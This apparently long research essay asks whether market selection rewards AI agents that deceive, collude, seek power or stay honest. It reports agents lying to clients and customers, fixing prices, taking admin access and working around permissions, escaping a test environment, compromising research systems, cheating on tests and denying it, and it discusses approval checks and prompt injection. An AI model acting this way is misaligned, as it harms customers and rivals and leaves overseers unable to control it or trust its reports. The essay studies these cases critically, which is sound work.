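Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, also used selection, but rewarded wealth instead of correct or short answers. Their agents played the Donor Game, in which one agent can give some of its resources to another, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, so they could give less to agents who had been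 stingy with others.

Each population had 12 agents. After every generation the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while populations of GPT-4o became less generous. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking may not apply to current ones, but the results show that the same survival rule can push different models in opposite directions.

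Small differences at the start may also have mattered. Cooperation took off in three of the five Claude runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where cooperation failed. Five runs are too few to show a threshold near 50%, though Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is one.

Selection may not explain the whole difference between the models. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Each model may therefore have drifted towards its usual level of generosity whenever it wrote a new strategy, whichever agents survived. The experiment had no neutral condition to test this. The agents also knew that the richest half would survive, so they could plan for it, unlike the agents in the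 arithmetic market.

### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different life histories, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning version. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

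GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content before and after training. The table shows the results of the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
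| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media.

The headline figures make these changes sound larger than they are. El and Zou report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, as the share of posts containing any rose from about two in a hundred to about five. One of those posts gave a bombing's death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. Some of the headline figures also pair results from different models, such as Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

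It isn't clear that the falsehoods persuaded the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but won hardly any more often. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

In one example, a trained model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description didn't mention silicone. If audiences like concrete detail and the model has few true details to offer, training it to be more concrete could make it invent some. This would resemble a correlated response, with training in place of selection. Researchers could test this by giving the model plenty of true details and seeing whether the falsehoods still increased.

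The harm also depended on who was judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts. The models still became more persuasive, but on average election disinformation didn't rise, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misleading sales pitches, populism and social media disinformation still increased on average, though the disinformation rose much less than with the first audience.

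Human participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy the product. None of them received it and found out whether the description was true.

### Agents that revise their own tactics

An agent can also become more deceptive by learning from its own defeats. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses "evolving" to mean this kind of learning. Two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. Afterwards, an agent studies the transcript and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers measured the effect of one such rewrite and did not use a population of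 agents in which some could outlast others.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and Qwen's from 8% to 44%. The share of their turns containing deceptive claims rose from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 68% for Qwen.

But the six models already told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94% of sessions before any rewriting. GPT-5 won eight times as often after the rewrite but lied only moderately more, so it probably also learned other ways to persuade.

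Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honest strategies and others towards deceptive ones. Gemini won every contract when it used an honest strategy. But honest strategies worked less well on unfamiliar contracts, where Qwen won 67% of the time with an honest strategy and 100% with a deceptive one.

The experiment can't show how a truthful bidder would do. The auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from the supposedly honest versions of Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 from agents without steering. The researchers interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, but they had defined the measure as the number of deceptive claims.

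Agents that set prices can harm customers without lying to them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that pairs of AI pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level even though no selection was applied. Their prices were higher when the prompt emphasised long-run profit than when it mentioned undercutting the rival.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested whether better prompts would strengthen this tendency. Two GPT-5.2 agents each set the price of one product over 30 periods, in four markets. Another model then used both agents' records to rewrite their shared guidance, and the process ran three times. An early version of the guidance advised agents to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors did. The final version favoured a steady discount from the competitor's price.

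Total profit didn't rise significantly, since the agents were already charging more than the competitive price. But prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. Real competitors wouldn't normally let one adviser read both sets of accounts, though two shops that bought the same pricing software might be in a similar position.

This kind of collusion seems easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that it weakens when the agents differ from each other, and that telling agents to avoid it brings prices down almost to cost. But sellers have little reason to give that instruction, because the extra money comes from customers, who don't choose the pricing agent. If one model wins most of the market, more sellers will run identical agents, which makes collusion easier.

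### When nothing evolves

Agents can also fail their users as a group without any selection, training or revision. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. The agents in each team had to share something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

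The teams usually did worse than a single agent. With a shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. In group orders and bookings, one user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured this request about twice as often as the teams. Depending on the model, an agent overrode the request at least once in 65 to 77% of team sessions.

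Much of this looks like poor coordination more than selfishness. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of sessions that agent ordered before the message appeared in its conversation. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 sessions and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block.

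In the computing task, though, competition could reward harmful behaviour. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, while Opus 5 agents never did. Sessions with such interference usually completed more valuable work than sessions of the same scenario without it. A company that judged agents only by the work completed might therefore choose ones that interfere, even though it didn't want interference. The experiment had no buyers, so we don't know whether companies would choose such agents or would respond to complaints from the affected users.

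### What if buyers can check the work?

The table sorts the experiments by what caused the behaviour and shows what the people or agents making the choices could see.

| Study | What changed | Cause | What the choosers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Which prompts were common | Selection by bankruptcy | Mistakes in one market, only length in the other |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Which strategies were common | Selection and the agents' own planning | Recent donations |
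| El and Zou | The models' weights | Training on an audience's choices | The message, without the facts behind it |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's instructions | The agent's own strategy | The bidders' claims |
| Tian | Guidance that two agents shared | Revision by another model | Prices |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Nothing | Separate agents for separate users | No one was choosing |

The simulated buyers had few ways to discover that an agent had misled them. Pilgrim and colleagues note that inaccurate agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work, but that in some fields customers can't or don't.

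Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking would have been enough. Suppose each token costs 1, and the buyer also checks a fraction c of the answers and fines the agent 500 for each mistake it finds. The average agents from the end of the two markets would then earn the following per round:

terse agent (160 tokens, 10% correct): 100 − 160 − 0.90 × 500c

careful agent (443 tokens, 94% correct): 100 − 443 − 0.06 × 500c

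The careful agent comes out ahead only if the buyer checks more than two thirds of the answers (c > 0.67). If the fine were 5,000, checking 7% would be enough. Both agents lose money at these prices, but paying them more per answer wouldn't change which one does better.

Real buyers can impose penalties similar to these fines, such as cancelling a contract. Programmers can also easily check a model's work by running the code. This fits the pattern on OpenRouter, where buyers reward capability much more in programming than in trivia. People asking for personal advice may never learn whether it was good, and they are less likely to check because they enjoy flattery.

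The simulated audiences lacked other defences that ordinary customers have. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a model for making things up. Ying and colleagues say that their bidding contest may not capture how reputations develop over time. A client who hired a firm that lied about its timetable would find out when the work was late, and might warn others.

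AI judges may become more realistic stand-ins for customers as people start using AI assistants to shop. El and Zou argue that a seller's model would then compete for another model's approval, as it did in their simulation. But a shopping assistant could also read reviews and check a product's specifications, which their simulated customers could not do.

The toy markets also fixed things that a developer could change. For example, the agents in the arithmetic market had no calculator. With one, they could have given answers that were both short and correct, and charging for tokens might have done little harm to accuracy. Animal breeders mostly have to work with the genetic correlations they find, but an AI developer can sometimes break a link between two traits with a new tool or a better model. The developer has to know about the link first, which is hardest for traits that nobody measures.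 A useful next experiment would be to charge for tokens in a market for personal advice, where there is no answer key, and have experts score the advice without letting their scores affect which agents survive.

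## Does demand for autonomous agents favour power-seeking?

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check blocked it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The word "autonomy" could describe both the user's delegation and the agent's small-scale power-seeking here. The user let the agent choose its own steps, which saves work. The agent then tried to gain far more access than the task needed. It may only have been trying to finish the job, since a broad role is often the simplest one certain to work, and human engineers sometimes choose one for the same reason.

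A more worrying agent would keep the extra access, money or computing power and use it later to avoid removal, as Hendrycks fears. Strong sales of agents don't show that people choose, knowingly or not, ones that take more than they were given.

### The case for agents over tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed that advanced AI could remain a "tool". Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route but does not drive the car.

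In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that tool AIs would lose to agents, partly because agents are faster. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

Suppose an agent does an hour of work on a task and needs 30 one-minute approvals. The task takes 90 minutes with approvals and 60 without, so dropping them makes it 1.5 times as fast. If a new model works ten times as fast, the task takes 36 minutes with approvals and six without, so dropping them makes it six times as fast. The temptation to stop supervising therefore grows as models improve, even if supervision is as useful as before.

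Supervision may also become less useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs play as teams. At first the human partners improved their teams' play, but from around 2007 their mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, or how long to work on a problem, should learn more efficiently than one that can't. And an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. But this argument has the same weakness as the claim that loose rules beat strict ones. An extra option helps only if the agent knows when not to use it, and Gwern accepts that the agent would need enough experience to learn this.

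The economic argument has held up well, as the growth of coding agents shows. The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Chatbots learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no actions in the world, and developers trained them to use tools afterwards. Gwern later noted how well GPT-3, a text predictor, could imitate agents. Developers could therefore turn tools into agents fairly easily, without building a different kind of system from the start.

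Gwern adds in his summary that "agent AIs want more agency", which is a claim about the systems rather than their buyers. *Tools want to become agents* gives one reason to believe something similar. If you ask a planning system for the best way to use your resources, one of those resources is the system itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This is a reason to expect tools to recommend more delegation. But you can reject the recommendation, so it takes a further argument to show that agents will take more power for themselves.

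### How much autonomy do buyers grant?

Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. Requests in which the model called a software tool also became more common. By 2026, coding agents and general-purpose agents dominated OpenRouter's largest applications, according to Zhang and colleagues.

But traffic overstates how many customers have switched to agents. A programming request often includes more than 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, while the average request of any kind had about 5,400 tokens in total. One programmer's agent can therefore generate more traffic than several people asking for advice.

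Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes valuable work moving from chatbot conversations to tasks that people assign to agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long people let Claude Code work alone. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

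New users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this difference may come from distrustful users giving up on the product early. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in.

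Anthropic also classified nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and had access to only part of each customer's system. Even so, they show that buyers hadn't moved to full autonomy. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than people were giving them.

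AI labs are among the most eager buyers of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents are changing research inside the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

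A doubled success rate can much more than double the value of delegating. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour whether it succeeds or fails. The average saving per task is:

saving = success rate × 3 − 0.5

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% raises the time the researcher saves per task from about 11 minutes to about 53 minutes, nearly five times as much.

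The tasks changed between March and October, however, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Still, the median researcher's daily use of the agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, and for more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

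### Why people stop approving each step

Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions were probably harmless, but the company suspected that many people were approving requests without reading them. When Claude presented whole plans instead, users rejected 39% of them. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

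Anthropic tested how well approval works in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited by an outside firm. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then tested its automatic check, auto mode, on the same commands.

| | Automatic check blocked the command | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
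| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the check caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. They also became less careful as a session went on, catching about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

A developer who misses most dangerous commands gains little from reviewing requests. Suppose a developer's time costs $60 an hour, each request takes ten seconds to review, and a dangerous command costs $1,000 if it gets through. If the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, reviewing pays only if at least one command in about 800 is dangerous. If the developer caught all of them, that threshold would fall to one in 6,000. People who turn off approvals may therefore be making a reasonable choice about their own time, especially if somebody else would bear part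 of the loss.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

This change lets the agent work for longer without a person, but makes it less likely to get an administrator's role that nobody asked it to obtain. Delegated autonomy can therefore increase while some kinds of power-seeking become harder, and the company that sells the agent can influence both.

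Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agents are safe to leave alone. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant clicking but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. An outside company found that none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. They succeeded 5.8% of the time against an OpenAI model with a comparable check, and 19% of the time when that model had full access. The attackers hadn't tailored the attacks to the tested models, so a determined attacker might do better.

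### Open agents that spread anyway

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, spread very quickly in early 2026. It works with whichever AI model the user chooses and can use their files, messages and online accounts. Security researchers soon warned about malicious add-ons and about control panels that users had left open to the internet.

The warnings didn't stop OpenClaw from growing. In March, OpenRouter listed it as its largest public application, with 13.7 trillion tokens, compared with about five trillion for the next largest, the coding agent Kilo Code. OpenClaw's weekly use was still rising by 71%. Its slogan, "The AI that actually does things", fairly summarises Gwern's economic argument.

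OpenClaw's success shows that many people will accept, or fail to notice, serious risks in return for an agent that can act. This is evidence that agents with wide permissions sell. The known dangers came mainly from outsiders who could take over the agent or steal from its user, and didn't require the agent to seek anything for itself.

OpenClaw soon lost its lead to another open-source agent, Hermes Agent, which by 26 May had used 9.9 trillion tokens to OpenClaw's 6.25 trillion (Captain Jack Smith, *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*). Access to people's accounts evidently didn't make OpenClaw impossible to replace. We can't tell whether its security problems contributed, because the ranking doesn't show why users switched.

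The ranking is also a poor measure of satisfaction. It covers only applications that agree to be tracked, and it counts tokens. If two agents have the same number of users, one that takes five attempts to book a table will rank higher than one that succeeds on the first. Using tokens to measure fitness therefore makes agents that use more resources count as fitter almost by definition.

### What could turn delegation into power-seeking?

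Wide permissions let an agent take more than it needs, but something else has to make it do so, possibly training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, says that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

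Power-seeking could arise as a correlated response, meaning a side effect of selection for another trait. Customers want agents that keep going when something fails, and developers train for that persistence. But an agent should work around a bug and stop at a limit on its permissions. If training doesn't teach it the difference, an agent that gets better at working around bugs may also get better at working around those limits.

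Suppose two agents each finish 46 of 100 tasks unaided, and a missing permission blocks another five. The first agent asks for permission, and the second works around the restriction. If the developer counts only tasks finished without help, the first agent scores 46 and the second 51. Training or selection on that score would favour overreach, even though nobody wanted it. If the developer examines how each task was done and counts a workaround as a failure, the second agent has no advantage.

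If the customer grants the five requests, both agents finish 51 tasks, and the second saves the customer five short interruptions. For the customer, that is a small benefit compared with the risk of an agent that ignores limits. The market would favour the second agent mainly if customers never saw how it completed its tasks.

Training can also encourage agents to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, as Anthropic trains Claude to do. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of the times it stopped itself, it did so to request missing credentials or access. The billing incident shows that it didn't always ask when it should have, but these findings show that developers can select against overreach while selling longer runs.

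### Does a profit goal bring out dishonesty?

A company might also give an agent a goal so broad that gathering resources becomes part of the job. Andon Labs designed its Vending-Bench test around such a goal. A model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored highest so far on the test. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It falsely told customers it had refunded them, lied to suppliers, and, in a version with several businesses, coordinated prices with competing agents. This fits the earlier finding that pricing agents charged more when their instructions stressed long-run profit.

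These results are good evidence that a profit goal can lead a model to lie and fix prices even though its developer trained it to be honest. But the model also showed signs of having detected that it was in a simulation, so it may have produced the lies as moves in a game. It also isn't clear how much money the model made by lying. To find out, researchers could run the same model with and without an explicit ban on deception and compare the final balances.

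The test is weaker evidence of power-seeking. The owner asked for as much money as possible, so an agent that piles up money is doing what it was told. Its dishonesty harms customers and suppliers, much as the careless firm's agent does in Hendrycks's account. A better test of power-seeking would set a limited goal, such as selling 500 cans by Friday, and check whether the agent kept gathering money or access after selling them.

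In a 2025 trial with real goods, by contrast, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money rather than accumulating resources, partly because staff talked it into discounts and it sold some items below cost. The trial used an older model and didn't instruct it to win by any means, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that the same developer's models can be either too agreeable or too ruthless, depending on their instructions and abilities.

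### Agents that keep their earnings

An agent with its own money could become harder to control, especially if it paid for its own computing. It could then keep running as long as it earned enough, even if no one still wanted it. Some AI systems have copied themselves in tests, but a copy needs a computer to run on and usually someone to pay for it.

Suppose such an agent earns a return of r a month on its money and keeps a fraction k of the profit, paying the rest to its owner. Its funds grow at a monthly rate of:

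growth = k × r

An agent that earns a return of 2% a month and keeps all of it doubles its money in about three years. Over the same period, an agent's money grows by 43% if it keeps half the return and doesn't grow if it pays everything out. If agents could use their own funds to run more copies of themselves, those that kept the most would become more common. Selection would then favour resource-gathering directly, rather than through a correlated response.

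An owner who decides which agents to run will prefer those that pay out their earnings, because an agent that pays out nothing is worthless to them. Owners may still let an agent reinvest for a while, as shareholders let companies do, if they expect larger payments later. That would be delegation, but it would become power-seeking if the agent kept the money against the owner's wishes.

The step at which an agent starts paying its own bills matters more than the others. While people pay the bills, they can stop running an agent that costs more than it earns. They lose much of that control when the agent pays for itself, and such an agent would be closer to feral AI than to an ordinary commercial product.

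Agents already handle money in some sense. One of the most autonomous groups of actions Anthropic found, trading cryptocurrency for profit, scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and an agent that places trades doesn't necessarily own the proceeds. In the office shop, the agent managed the money, but people could end the trial at any time. Neither case shows an agent supporting itself.

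### Do buyers reject agents that take too much?

Most buyers presumably want agents that stop when told and stay within budget. On this view, an agent that uses extra resources is simply expensive, and competition should remove it.

The OpenRouter data offer some support for this. Zhang and colleagues compared models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. At the same capability, price per token and speed, the reasoning models' share relative to the outside option was only about a seventh of the other models'. The researchers think this is because reasoning models use more tokens for the same task, so the whole job costs more. The penalty was much smaller when they allowed models from the same lab to substitute more closely for each other, so its size is uncertain.

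But buyers will accept a wasteful agent if it is capable enough. Suppose a new agent doubles the cost of each task, and buyers react as they would to a doubled price. By the researchers' main estimates, an extra 0.17 standard deviations of capability would make up for this, which the best models gain in about nine weeks. At the highest estimate of price sensitivity, it would take about five and a half months of progress. Agents that use more resources can therefore spread when they are also more capable, although buyers would still prefer the same capability for less money.

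Builders of coding applications can also drop a model quickly. A new leading version typically enters a coding application's ten most-used models in the week it reaches the marketplace. Its share within those applications then halves in seven to fourteen weeks, depending on how the researchers count weeks when it has fallen out of the top ten. Builders who noticed a model regularly overspending or ignoring instructions to stop would have plenty of chances to replace it.

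Overreach by agents also harms the labs that build them. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after it discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that one kind of training on OpenAI's latest models intended for release stayed paused for two weeks. In a market where a leading model loses half its share in three months, a two-week delay is a commercial loss.

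The argument about cost works best for resources that appear on a bill, and extra access often costs nothing at first. If an agent gives itself an administrator's role and finishes the job sooner, its owner may notice only the time saved. The unneeded role might stay in place for months before anyone misuses it, and by then the owner has probably switched to another model version. Buyers are therefore more likely to punish an agent for wasting tokens than for collecting permissions.

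Buyers are also less likely to object to overreach when it harms someone else. In the last section's shared computing task, some agents cancelled other users' jobs. Their results come closest to showing that overreach benefits an agent, though the busiest sessions may have given them more opportunities to interfere.

There is still no evidence on whether agents that overstep gain customers from equally capable ones that don't. A company that runs many agents could test this by recording how often each model version requests or obtains access that its task doesn't need. It could then show the record to some customers and compare which versions they keep with which versions other customers keep. The comparison would show whether buyers tolerate overreach or just fail to notice it.

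## Does competition reward safe and honest behaviour?

Competition should reward safe and honest behaviour, but only if customers, or people acting for them, can find out how a model behaves. If a coding agent deletes the wrong files or reports success on a job it hasn't finished, the customer has to fix the problem. Another lab can win that customer by selling an agent that does neither, which gives labs a reason to compete on safety and honesty as well as ability.

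### A race towards alignment

People who fear a "race to the bottom" expect labs to skimp on testing to release models sooner. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has also given labs a strong incentive to build better alignment tools.

The main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One model tests another in long, realistic scenarios, trying to draw out deception, sabotage, sycophancy and other faults, and a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number that engineers can improve step by step. Misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with real progress, but not xAI.

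xAI, the exception, faced the same competitors as the other labs, so competition alone evidently isn't enough to make a lab improve. The other three may have improved because their staff cared about alignment, because they finally had a way to measure it, or because they feared regulation. If customers were the cause, labs should have improved most on the faults that lose them business, but Rinehart doesn't compare faults in this way.

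Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies learn what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier. This is a reason to keep building and testing, provided someone notices the mistakes in time. Rinehart grants that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

### Can rivals with bad aims keep one another honest?

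Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can sometimes do as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model. In their setup, a user, Alice, has to choose an action but lacks some information that the AI models have. Each provider wants to influence her choice and decides in advance how its model will converse with her. Alice knows how each model behaves, talks to all of them, and then chooses the action that looks best for her.

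The key assumption concerns the mix of the providers' aims. For every action and situation, the same weighted average of their payoffs has to match Alice's payoff, apart from a constant c and an error of at most ε:

Alice's payoff ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one. No single provider has to share Alice's aims, but the providers' biases have to cancel out.

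The paper's example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose a patient would do slightly better on drug Y than on drug X. Each company cares about the patient's health but also, to use invented numbers, gains 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

| Doctor's choice | Patient's health | Payoff to X's maker | Payoff to Y's maker | Average payoff |
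|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Drug Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The average payoff equals the patient's health, so the assumption holds exactly. Suppose both models omit the evidence for Y, and the doctor prescribes X. Y's maker could raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.8 by having its model report the evidence truthfully, so the omission won't last.

The general proof is similar. Suppose Alice is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. If any provider switched to advising her as that adviser would, her payoff would rise, and so would the weighted average of the providers' payoffs. At least one provider must therefore gain from the change, and it can make the change itself. This step assumes that Alice acts on the truth in the same way whoever tells her. Once no provider wants to change its model, Alice's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what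 a perfectly aligned model would give her.

The biases cancel only if the providers want different things. If both drug makers would rather the doctor prescribe a rival's drug than none, neither has a reason to reveal that the patient needs no treatment. Chatbot companies may also share an interest in keeping users happy and talking. Every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's side, so asking several of them wouldn't have cancelled out the flattery.

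Collina and colleagues tested whether a suitable mix exists. In one experiment, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with a prompt representing the user's values and then with up to 100 rewordings of that prompt representing imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mix of the rewordings matched the user much better than any single one did. This isn't very surprising, because the rewordings were all versions of the same prompt, so their errors would tend to cancel out. In a harder test, which used answers to real opinion polls, a mix of different language models again came closer to people's views than any one model did. But this test didn't measure what companies gain from their users' choices.

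Most companies rely mainly on one model, and Collina and colleagues also cover this case. Alice tries all the models, works out how well she would do with each on average, and then uses only the best. Under the same assumption about the mix, she again does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model, because the models compete to be chosen. But she has to be able to judge the models during the trial, and buyers can't judge some traits this way.

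### Quality that buyers can't see

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars won't accept that price, so they don't sell. The average car then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

Suppose half the AI agents on sale are careful and half are careless. A careful agent is worth $100 a month to a buyer and costs its lab $80 to supply. A careless one is worth $40 and costs $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value of $70, so the careful labs lose money. Once those labs leave the market, buyers pay only $40. With these numbers, careful labs can stay in business only if at least two thirds of agents are careful.

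Labs differ somewhat from car owners. They do most of the work of making a model careful before the first sale, so a lab that gets no reward for this work will probably do less of it and stay in the market. A lab may also not know about some of its model's faults.

Repeat business solves the problem when buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but sometimes they never learn it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence qualities" for such qualities. For example, a patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix may recover as well as one whose appendix was diseased, and so may never learn that the operation was unnecessary.

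| Behaviour | When can the buyer judge it? |
|---|---|
| Answering slowly | Within minutes |
| Writing code that doesn't run | On first use |
| Deleting the buyer's files | Usually soon afterwards |
| Passing a test by cheating | After checking how the agent did it |
| Giving one-sided personal advice | Perhaps never |
| Damaging someone else's system | When the victim complains, if the victim can trace it |

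Buyers may even reward faults they can't see, such as cheating on tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. A buyer who chose by pass rate would have favoured the models that did this.

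The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions made four models cheat more. Buyers also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating afterwards. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats its results as minimum rates, since that model may miss some cases.

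Customers complain about the misbehaviour they can see. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. About 43% describe overeagerness and 17% destructive actions, but only 6% describe cheating and 1% tampering with tests. Users may rarely encounter cheating and test tampering, or may rarely notice them. The reports are unverified and come largely from sites popular with programmers, and an AI classifier sorted them. They still suggest that competition gives developers more reason to stop agents from breaking things than from faking results.

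### Do agents that cheat less sell more?

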